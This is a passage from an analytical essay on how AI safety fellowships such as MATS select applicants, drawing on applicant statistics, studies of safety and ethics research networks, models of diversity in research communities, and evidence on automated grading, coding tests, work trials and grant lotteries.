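| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 5.1% | 2.2% |

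Applicants could choose several tracks, so the same person may appear in three rows of the table even if their offer came through only one track. A track describes the work someone wants to do, not what they studied, so a psychologist who wanted to run experiments on language models would count as empirical. The table suggests that applicants interested in policy had a somewhat harder time getting an offer, but it can't show how many political scientists or lawyers applied.

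The only information MATS gives on applicants' career stage is their education. Between summer 2024 and winter 2026, the share of applicants at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, and the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. This is the opposite of the trend described in MATS's commentary, towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications. The doctoral share then dropped to 8% in summer 2026, but the education figures for that summer add up to only 75%, so missing answers probably explain much of the drop.

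Degrees are a poor measure of work experience, which some of the field's leaders think AI safety needs more of. One respondent to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* considered it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and run organisations than to recruit juniors. Experienced people can also recruit others through their own networks.

### Experienced people who found the door hard to open

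Thirteen professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, told interviewers in 2026 that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had attempted. They were part of a group of 18, mostly volunteers, which probably left out people who found the transition easy.

Their accounts are specific, though. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another finished weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with their submissions. Nine of the 18 didn't know which signs of ability employers were looking for. Seven eventually felt unable to keep trying, and five put their energy into their own projects.

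Employers had reasons to be cautious. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and reviewers spend about 30 seconds to five minutes on each application. Some candidates couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs. At another organisation, candidates with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Small organisations also worry about the damage a bad hire can do, and some would rather leave a post empty than risk one.

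Difficulty getting a job doesn't by itself show that the employer chose badly. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. If 20 strong candidates want one post, 19 will be rejected however good the selection is. But competition doesn't explain why some posts stay empty for months. Employers who have 20 plausible candidates and hire none are either looking for something very unusual or unable to tell which of the 20 would do well.

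The second explanation fits some of the evidence. Three organisations admitted having trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. A selector who can't interpret a long record in government or industry has to treat the candidate almost like a beginner, even if the record is informative. Selectors may also start with a low opinion of such candidates as a group. Several people told one applicant with more than 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The applicant replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information, which is what people in the field say they want.

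### How research fellowships filter people for other jobs

Some people in the field argue that its training routes focus too much on producing researchers. By one count from 2025, only three of the more than 20 full-time fellowships for people who wanted to learn AI safety were for those who didn't want to do research. None of the three admitted more than 2% of applicants. Yet leaders of AI safety organisations often say they also need managers, policy experts and people who can talk to the press.

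A fellowship gives its graduates contacts and shows employers that these graduates care about the subject. People who entered the field as researchers therefore have an advantage when they later apply to run an organisation or work on policy. Those who would have been excellent at such jobs, but were good rather than excellent at research, may never be considered for them.

This filter could remove most of the best policy candidates even if research ability and policy ability are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and fellowships take the top 5% on research ability. Only about 24% of the people in the top 5% on policy ability would get in, and employers who hired only from fellowships would miss the other 76%.

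MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* offers some support. In summer 2026, reviewers rated 423 applicants for policy and governance work, and streams ranked 32 of them. None of the 91 applicants rated low for research skills was ranked, though about seven would have been if research ratings had made no difference. The research rating also predicted who was ranked better than the ratings for analytical communication or soft skills did, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.66 and 0.61. This evidence is partly circular, because the rating helped decide which applicants the streams saw. MATS also has good reason to want researchers on its policy projects, since it is a research programme. The filter does harm only if employers treat the fellowship as a test of fitness for other work.

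Someone who has hired many people in the field defended favoring a former MATS fellow over an applicant with a business degree for a senior management post. They said they could teach the fellow to manage people, but couldn't teach the other applicant enough about the technology to decide which projects mattered. A mathematician agreed, having tried to teach technical skills to non-technical staff, all of whom dropped out.

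This defence is persuasive for jobs that involve choosing between technical projects, but weaker for a press officer or a head of operations. The same hirer mentioned four successful recruits who had looked less committed on paper than the MATS fellow. The organisation would probably have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their CVs hadn't happened to recognise what made them stand out, whereas everyone there knew what doing well at MATS meant.

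### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

The effect of a narrow intake on the research is harder to see than its effect on applicants. AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can challenge. Its researchers share several interests with safety researchers, including how to understand opaque models and how people can supervise them, so a lack of joint work between the two groups might be a sign that the safety community is narrow.

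Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same community, either safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between people, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors.

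Roytburg and Miller also argue that a handful of people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist between any two groups in it. The network's shape also explains why the connection looks fragile. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cut the share to 13.2% with the real labels and to 14.1% with shuffled ones.

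Roytburg and Miller's method of labelling authors may also have created some of the separation. They labelled each paper by counting its safety and ethics keywords, then labelled authors according to their papers. If a "pure" safety author is someone whose papers are all purely about safety, that person can't have written anything with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would have made at least one of them "mixed". Shuffling labels among authors ignores this restriction. It would have been fairer to shuffle the papers' labels and then relabel the authors.

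Just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed, which doesn't fit well with the idea of two closed communities. The study is reasonable evidence that many researchers keep to one side, but it probably overstates how strictly they do. It also can't show whether selection is the cause. People may work apart because they use different methods, belong to different university departments or disagree about which risks deserve attention.

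### Which harms the papers mention

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Harm to people or social groups came up in 11.3% of the safety abstracts and 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 1% of the safety papers involved studies of people, while 94% relied on automated measurements.

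Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety inherited a narrow idea of whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. The figures alone can't establish that, partly because some of the contrast comes from how they defined their categories. They classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. Mentioning catastrophic risk in an abstract also didn't by itself count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on preventing AI-assisted pandemics could fall into the 89% that mentioned no such harm.

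The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research plausibly causes practical problems. Several papers showed that tools for making models safer, such as filters for toxic language, can harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem rather than a fault in a safety method, so a safety team that didn't read ethics papers could easily build such a filter and think it worked.

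Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with scheming and deception by models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or AI control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to). Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72%. So these conferences had almost as few papers on the catastrophes that led many people into the field as they had on racial harm.

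That may reflect conferences more than AI safety. Much of the work on scheming and control appears in reports, preprints and forum posts. Many people who publish safety papers at conferences also have no known link to the network of fellowships and funders. At two large machine-learning conferences in 2026, only about 150 of 954 safety papers had an identified link to a recognised safety organisation or funder, though the real number is somewhat higher because acknowledgements are easy to miss. But neither Silva and Oduro's figures nor the co-authorship study can show how choosing fellows through their connections affects research, since most of the authors probably never went through a fellowship.

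### When a close community settles too early

Lacking direct evidence, philosophers and economists have used models to work out how a community's structure might affect its results. One of the best known is in Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Researchers in the model choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses the method they believe is better, shares the results with the people they are connected to, and updates their beliefs based on all the results they have seen.

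A few unlucky results can lead everyone to drop the better method. Nobody then tests it, so no new evidence corrects the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results.

As a simplified example, suppose ten researchers slightly favour a new method that works 60% of the time, and each tests it twice. They will give it up if more tests fail than succeed.

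1. If all ten pool their 20 results, there is a 12.8% chance that failures outnumber successes and everyone gives up.
2. If they work as two separate teams of five, each team sees ten results and has a 16.6% chance of giving up.
3. Both teams give up only 2.8% of the time. Otherwise at least one team carries on testing, and the other can learn from it later.

Each separate team is more likely to give up on a good method by mistake, because it has less evidence. The community as a whole is much less likely to, but it is slower, since a team that gave up may ignore the method until it hears from the other team.

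Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the model with a wider range of assumptions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that sharing less helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few researchers, each round produced little data and the difference between the methods was small. In easier cases, sharing everything did no harm and saved time.

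AI safety resembles the hard cases in some ways. It has few researchers, results come slowly, and many of them share offices and read the same forum. But funders can pay someone to keep working on an unpopular idea, which nobody in the model can do. Researchers in the model also know when a test has succeeded, whereas safety researchers often disagree about whether a method has worked.

The model represents who hears from whom, but not the researchers' backgrounds. People with identical backgrounds could avoid the trap by working in separate teams, and recruiting from more countries might not prevent it if everyone followed the same discussion. So a wider intake helps in this way only if newcomers start with different beliefs or spend some time working apart. On this view, moving Marek from Wrocław to Berkeley might make him a better researcher but also make the field slightly more likely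 to make a shared mistake.

### Whether a varied group can beat an able one

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a more direct case for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, people take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it. Each person looks for improvements in their own way, so different people get stuck on different solutions.

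Suppose there are four research plans, with values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Lena can turn either of the two worst plans into the one worth 3, but can't improve on that. Marek can turn the plan worth 1 into the one worth 2, and the plan worth 3 into the one worth 4, but gets stuck at 2. Starting from a random plan, Lena averages 3.25 and Marek 3.0, so Lena is better alone. Two people who think exactly like Lena still average 3.25, but Lena and Marek together always reach 4, because each can improve the plan where the other gets stuck.

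Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that no single person always finds the best one, and that somebody in the population can improve any solution that isn't the best. Under these and some technical conditions, a large enough group chosen at random from a large enough population will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best individual performers.

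The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. As the population grows, it contains more and more exact copies of the best performer, until the "best" group consists entirely of copies, which all get stuck in the same places. The random group grows until it contains every kind of person, and the theorem assumes that such a group can always find an improvement. Thompson also thought that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefit of randomness more than diversity.

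Daniel Singer disputed the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that differences between the members do explain the simulations' results. But those results depend on the kind of problem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that groups of top performers could do better when skill on one problem carried over to similar ones, as research taste is supposed to do.

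Thompson's objection greatly weakens the theorem as a guide to admissions. The 126 people who received MATS offers in summer 2026 weren't copies of one another, and a weak fellow can make a project worse or use up a mentor's time. But, as in the example with Lena and Marek, a programme that already has several people who get stuck in the same place may still gain more from a slightly weaker applicant with a different approach than from another strong one with the same approach.

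### From similar people to similar research

A narrow intake narrows the research only if similar people also choose similar things to study, and they don't always. The ten researchers in the TASTE study came from two closely linked organisations, yet at first they preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. But those proposals all grew out of questions from one fellowship, and researchers who disagree about them could still overlook the same missing topics.

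Training seems to affect which methods people value. Bo and colleagues asked their 93 researchers how useful it would be to study people directly when assessing various AI risks, compared with methods such as automated tests. Technical researchers favoured studying people less than social scientists and others who study AI in its social setting did, and they worked with other disciplines less often than any other group. The difference in attitudes was moderate, and for serious present-day risks technical researchers still leaned towards studying people on average. All groups said they studied people less than they would like, mostly for lack of time and money.

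Some of the pressure towards familiar topics comes after selection. In 17 follow-up interviews, Bo and colleagues heard from junior researchers whose mentors opposed research on people or saw little value in it. One woman avoided it because she thought colleagues would see her as doing "woman" research. She said, "I want to be accepted as a theoretical researcher." Her group had admitted her, but its attitudes discouraged her from work she might otherwise have done. For the same reason, a programme could admit more women without its research changing.

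There is some evidence from research on responsible AI in general that who does the work affects the result. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of people who work in AI, cites research linking unrepresentative workforces to poorer services and to models that capture fewer perspectives. The link is most plausible for problems that only some people meet in daily life, such as a filter that misreads their dialect. It is less clear that it applies to proving a theorem about how an agent behaves.

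The best reply to worries about narrowness is that a young field needs shared assumptions. Researchers who agree on what the problem is can build on one another's results without arguing about the basics in every paper. Thomas Kuhn made a similar point about science generally in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). AI safety has too few researchers to pursue every approach, and spreading them across too many could leave each without enough people to make progress. Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), supports part of this reply. It found that disagreement helps a community for a while but hurts it if it goes on too long.

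Researchers have reason to share some assumptions, but a fellowship doesn't need to select people who already hold them, because it can explain its view of the problem in the first week. The case for sharing assumptions is also weaker in a field where nobody yet knows which methods will work, because a wrong assumption is hardest to notice when everybody shares it.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "diversity" to mean different things. Demographic diversity concerns who the researchers are, disciplinary diversity concerns what they trained in, and intellectual diversity concerns what they believe and which approaches they would try. More researchers from racial minorities might have spotted the faulty filters sooner, more psychologists might run more studies of users, and more people who doubt the field's favourite methods might stop it from settling on them too early. A programme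 can easily get one kind of diversity without the others. If Marek learned about alignment from the same posts as Lena, he would bring a different nationality to a Berkeley fellowship but perhaps no new approach.

If he had come from control engineering and had his own view of which risks matter most, he would be more likely to try something new. He would also have found it harder to get into MATS in summer 2026, because its central score marked down experience in distant fields and streams less often ranked people who disagreed with the established ordering of risks.

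## Ways of selecting that depend less on connections

Central review can help an applicant whom no mentor knows, and its scores don't have to penalize experience in distant fields. When each stream reads its own applications, Marek's chances depend on whether one busy mentor can make sense of his background. A central review collects the same evidence about every applicant and scores it by the same rules, so it mainly reduces unequal information. If reviewers can't see names, they also have less opportunity to give credit for belonging. Central review does little about unequal access, because Marek still has to hear about the fellowship and apply.

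### What happened when MATS centralised its review

Until summer 2025, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. Staff added some central review for winter 2026. For summer 2026, a language model graded applicants against fixed rubrics before any stream chose among them. For empirical research, machine-learning engineering counted for half of the technical mark, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. MATS calls the process "partially-blinded" but doesn't say what it hid or from whom. Mentors still made the final choice, often after an interview, so any blinding had ended by then.

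MATS still has a central application stage. Its winter 2027 application includes a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems, and MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates in the second stage.

The table shows how mentors rated fellows out of 10 in the four cohorts before the full change.

| Cohort | Who reviewed applications | Average rating | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
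|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Streams | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2025 | Streams | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | Streams | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | Streams, with some central review | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS concludes that partial central review brought no visible jump in quality. Its table is slightly more encouraging, since 40% of the winter 2026 fellows scored 8 or higher, compared with 26% of the three earlier cohorts combined. But MATS measured performance somewhat differently from cohort to cohort, and the previous winter's fellows had also done better than either summer's. Mentors probably also judge fellows against one another, which would keep the average steady even if selection improved.

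MATS doesn't seem to have published mentors' ratings for summer 2026, the first cohort selected entirely through the central process, and the autumn fellows started only on 28 September. People outside MATS therefore can't yet tell whether the new process picks better researchers.

Simple automated grading of CVs may be a poor guide to how mentors rate fellows. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a language model read earlier fellows' CVs and sorted each skill as familiar, applied or expert. The number of skills in each group explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort and 6% in another. Three columns of random numbers would have explained about 4% and 5%, while human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%. However, the summer 2026 rubrics used much more than these counts, and MATS hasn't tested the full rubrics on earlier cohorts.

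A randomised trial in Ghana gives better evidence that a model can screen applications. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, worked with a non-profit that places graduates as teachers in poor rural schools. They randomly assigned 697 applicants to three groups. Staff graded the essays in the first group. In the second, staff also graded the essays but could see grades from the model GPT-4. In the third, GPT-4 alone decided who passed. Assessors who didn't know which group the successful applicants came from then spent a day evaluating them.

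Automatic screening raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 26%. Giving staff the model's grades made no clear difference, because they overrode the model in most cases. These rates seem to be shares of all applicants, so a screen that invited more people to the assessment day would also raise them. The trial also didn't measure how well the people hired taught. Still, the model graded strangers against a fixed rubric, which is the task MATS uses it for.

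One central score can't suit every mentor. MATS found that interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while oversight and control streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. A central score may therefore screen out an applicant whom one stream would rank first, because it gives too little weight to the skills that stream's mentor wants.

### What the coding test predicted

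A coding test should measure skill about equally reliably for Lena and Marek, so it makes selectors' information about them less unequal, at least on coding. Yet the CodeSignal test that MATS used in three cohorts predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. The table breaks this result down by cohort and type of mark, using figures from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* The correlations cover only people who became fellows, 57 to 71 per cohort.

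| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with overall rating | With domain skill | With AI safety knowledge | With mission alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.14 |

Most of the strongest negative correlations involve AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. This is probably because applicants could get in for either their coding skill or these qualities. Learning to code is unlikely to make people care less about AI risk.

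Suppose half of all applicants code well, half are strongly committed to safety, and the two traits are unrelated. If a programme admits everyone with at least one of these strengths, all the weak coders it admits will be committed, but only half of the strong coders will be. Coding skill will then be associated with lower commitment among fellows, although the two were unrelated among applicants. This effect, together with range restriction, could hide a real benefit of coding skill in the overall rating.

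MATS has since changed its coding test but still uses one. In autumn 2026, applicants had to write ways of evaluating a language model's output. The applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* got in with 435 out of 600, which looked very low beside the scores people were posting on Reddit. The coding assessment for winter 2027 takes three to five hours.

MATS also used the coding test to advance applicants it would otherwise have cut. In summer 2026 it let 14 applicants with top coding scores through to the streams by a special route. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest central scores. MATS takes this as clear evidence that the route added value.

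The comparison is weak evidence for the coding test because the regular entrants in it had an average central score of only 0.06, so either they were extremely weak on paper or their scores were incomplete. The 14 people who came in through the coding test averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 for all empirical applicants who reached the streams. A fairer benchmark is the share of all later-stage empirical applicants whom streams ranked, which was 19%. If each of the 14 had that same chance, five or more of them would be ranked about one time in ten. The route may well have found good people, but 14 applicants are too few to show that.

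### A test that MATS didn't design

The central score can be checked against a work test as well as mentors' ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI run a joint stream that sets a five-hour research-engineering task, designed separately from MATS's rubrics. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the central score with the task score for the 87 applicants who finished the task.

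The correlation between the central score and the task score was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation, 0.15, but its margin of error also includes zero. The correlation for the mathematics mark was −0.17.

All 87 had already passed several filters, so their central scores varied less than those of the full applicant pool. If the true correlation among all applicants were 0.3, and the 87 came at random from the half with the highest central scores, the correlation among the 87 would be about 0.19, well within the margin of error. Further filtering by the stream could have reduced it more. The central score might therefore help to remove weak applicants but be of little use in choosing among the rest.

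The stream that set the task seems to have given it a lot of weight. The six people it made offers to averaged 31.8, compared with 22.2 for the 80 it rejected after the task. Other streams ranked 29% of those 80, so a programme that used this one task for everybody would have lost some people other mentors wanted.

### Paid work trials

A mentor who can't get a trusted reference for Marek can give him a trial and watch him work. A trial makes up for the missing reference better than a short test does, because the mentor sees which problem he picks, how he reacts to a bad result and when he gives up. It also leaves less room for favoring applicants because they belong to the network, provided the mentor judges the work and not the person's contacts.

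*Neel Nanda MATS applications open* describes the selection process for Nanda's stream in early 2026. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then sent him their findings. About 32 joined a five-week online phase with a stipend, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He based admission to the 12-week fellowship in Berkeley largely on those sprints, and planned to take about eight people.

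Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 arrived with little interpretability experience. All his recent fellows have published a paper at a top machine-learning conference. These results are good, but Nanda is describing his own programme, and there is no comparison group to show how fellows chosen by CV and interview would have done. He calls his assessments "super noisy".

Some of the people Nanda turned down also benefited from the trial. In summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. This partly answers the objection that trials waste the time of everyone who fails.

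Even so, applicants do most of the work in the first round. If 300 people apply, they'll spend a total of at least 3,600 hours, about two years of full-time work, before anybody receives a stipend. A student with a free week can find the time more easily than a parent with a job. Most events in the online phase were between 5 and 8 pm British time, which would suit Marek in Wrocław but not somebody in Tokyo.

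A fellowship can serve as a work trial for a job. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's description, over 80% of the first cohort produced papers during a four-month project, and more than 40% later joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic could hire them based on what it had seen directly. But the programme rejects almost all applicants, so this kind of trial moves the difficult choice to the selection of fellows.

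### Programmes that take more people

Remote programmes address unequal access most directly. Marek can join one from Wrocław, and his supervisor there can then write the reference he lacks. One of them, SPAR, offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, when it expected to accept over 200 people, and more than 130 three-month projects the following spring. Because the work is part-time and unpaid, it costs the organisers little per person, but it's hard for people who need a second income.

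People disagree about whether such programmes are a good use of effort. In an online discussion, someone from MATS offered to bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS fellow, while accepting that other differences could confuse the comparison. A critic of MATS's selection agreed but thought it hardly mattered, having never claimed that MATS would do better by admitting everyone.

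The bet is probably right, but a lower average doesn't show that a programme is too large. Suppose a selective programme takes 100 people who each produce 10 units of good work, and a wider one takes 300 who each produce 4. The wider programme produces more in total, 1,200 units against 1,000. But if every participant needs the same amount of supervision, the selective programme produces two and a half times as much per hour of mentoring. Which programme is better depends on whether mentors or willing participants are scarcer, and employers in the field complain mostly about a shortage of supervisors.

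The averages also include what people would have achieved anyway. A better study would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place at MATS and compare those who went on to SPAR with those who didn't.

A regional centre could offer the same help in person. If an organisation in Warsaw gave Marek a desk and a supervisor, he could earn a reference without moving to Berkeley. Employers abroad would still have to learn whether to trust that supervisor's praise, so the centre would improve access to supervision sooner than it helped employers judge candidates.

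Anyone can enter an open competition, and judges can score the work without seeing names. This reduces both unequal access and the credit people get for belonging to a particular group, but competitions usually pay only the winners. If 200 people spend 40 hours each and ten win prizes, the other 190 will have done 7,600 hours of unpaid work in total and gained only practice.

### Drawing lots among good applicants

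When selectors can't tell which of several good applicants is best, they may choose someone they know. Drawing lots instead would stop familiarity from deciding these close cases, though it wouldn't help anyone get past the initial screening.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 partly by lottery since 2022. Expert assessors decide which applications are good enough, and the grants go to applications drawn at random from that group. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended*, one aim was to reduce assessors' work in a heavily oversubscribed scheme. In autumn 2024 the Academy began using the same method for seed grants to early-career researchers.

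Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported interim results after four rounds. Many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying for and winning grants, and the Academy's chief executive thought rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily.

The draw itself may not have caused the change. Before the trial, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke analysed earlier rounds of the scheme and found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding*. Both results can be true if the lottery mainly changed who applied. Applications rose after the switch, disproportionately among Asian and British Asian scholars. People who expected assessors to pass them over may have thought a draw gave them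 a fairer chance.

If so, the lottery mainly made access more equal, by persuading people to apply. The evidence compares one scheme before and after a change, so other causes are possible. Grants also differ from fellowships because no assessor has to spend three months supervising the winner. A fellowship would probably have to draw lots among people a mentor had already agreed to take. MATS had 63 such people on its summer 2026 waiting list.

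A small lottery would lower the quality of fellows very little. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 60 places, and the selectors' scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance. If the programme takes the 60 highest scorers, their later performance will average 0.79 standard deviations above the typical applicant's. If it instead takes the top 40 and draws the other 20 at random from the next 60, the average falls to 0.77.

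### Checking a process from the inside

To find out where connections matter, a programme can record how each applicant heard of it, who referred them and whether any selector already knew them or their work, then compare success rates at every stage.

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them through referrals. It interviews 40 of the referred applicants and makes offers to 10. It interviews 90 of the other 900 and makes offers to 22. Referred applicants were four times as likely to get an interview (40% against 10%), but about equally likely to get an offer once interviewed (25% against 24%). The staff would know to review their shortlisting rather than their interviews.

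Hiding names and employers at the shortlist stage would show whether the gap came from the applications themselves or from reviewers seeing those details. Reviewers could first score an application without the details, then see them and score it again. Awuah and colleagues similarly required staff who could use GPT-4's grades to record their own grade before seeing the model's. Comparing the two scores would show how much seeing names and employers raises insiders' scores and lowers outsiders' scores. This requires reviewing each application twice, so a programme with thousands of applicants might do it for a random sample of 200.

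Admitting some borderline applicants by lot would keep close decisions fair. It would also let a programme estimate what the fellowship adds by comparing the later results of those who win and lose the draw, since the two groups would differ only by luck. With 20 winners and 40 losers a year, the comparison would be very rough, and a programme would need about five years of results to detect an effect of a third of a standard deviation. Admitting the winners would also widen the range of scores among fellows, making it easier to see whether the scores predict anything.

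These ways of selecting people work only if someone also tracks the applicants who were rejected. Publications are a convenient measure because they're public, but they take time. MATS found that 14% of alumni whose latest cohort was winter 2026 had published something after about six months, compared with 62% of those from summer 2024, who had had about two years. A check at six months would therefore miss most of the work.

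*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes tell rejected applicants when they met the standard and lost out only for lack of space, and that other programmes let these applicants skip the first round. It also suggests a shared database of near misses, since many applicants already tick a box allowing programmes to pass on their details. The database would help people whom only one programme had noticed, but it could also spread a single mentor's mistaken enthusiasm for an applicant to every programme that used it.

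### Coaching, AI tools and references

As tests become more important, people have more reason to prepare for them, and the best advice may come from friends who have already taken them. Lena can ask a former fellow what last year's research test was like, but Marek can't. Nanda responds by publishing advice, recommended problems and examples of successful applications for everyone. MATS changes its tests and claims that the reasoning test needs no special preparation.

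A related worry is that a famous programme attracts people who are good at meeting its criteria. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and the critic in the online discussion saw the fall as a sign that this pressure was growing. The critic also thought MATS increasingly selected good machine-learning engineers over people with strategic judgement. The person from MATS agreed that more mentors now wanted people who could carry out research well, and was glad of it. Standard tests would strengthen this tendency, because it's much easier to test whether someone can write code than whether they would notice that a whole line of research was pointless. One mentor in the discussion had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to think for three months without producing anything, which would be hard to score with a rubric.

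AI tools make written answers less informative too. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that detection software flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). The software flagged about half the answers about technical governance but only 7 to 12% of the writing samples. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risk was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation seemed entirely their own.

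The lower rate could mean that reviewers penalised AI writing, or that weaker applicants relied on it more. The software also makes mistakes, and MATS warns that it may flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to correct their English. A strict rule would then hurt applicants like Marek, whom central review was supposed to help.

Selectors' suspicions aren't a reliable substitute. About 60% of applicants in the Ghanaian trial used a language model for their essays. Staff at first graded these essays much higher than the others. As staff learned to recognise the AI-assisted essays, they marked them down until the gap had halved, although the grading rules didn't mention AI.

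Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use AI tools, because researchers use them at work. This means nobody has to check for AI use, but it also makes an applicant's research taste harder to judge from a finished report, since the applicant may not have chosen the experiments. Asking applicants in a live conversation why they dropped one idea and kept another would help, but it would take more of the mentor's time.

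Removing references would discard useful evidence. A referee who praises only strong candidates can tell a mentor more than any test in MATS's data, and MATS still lists credible references among the marks of a strong applicant. A programme can keep that evidence but limit its influence by asking every referee the same specific questions and reading the answers only after scoring the work. A mentor who then moves one candidate above another would have to point to something the referee saw that candidate do.
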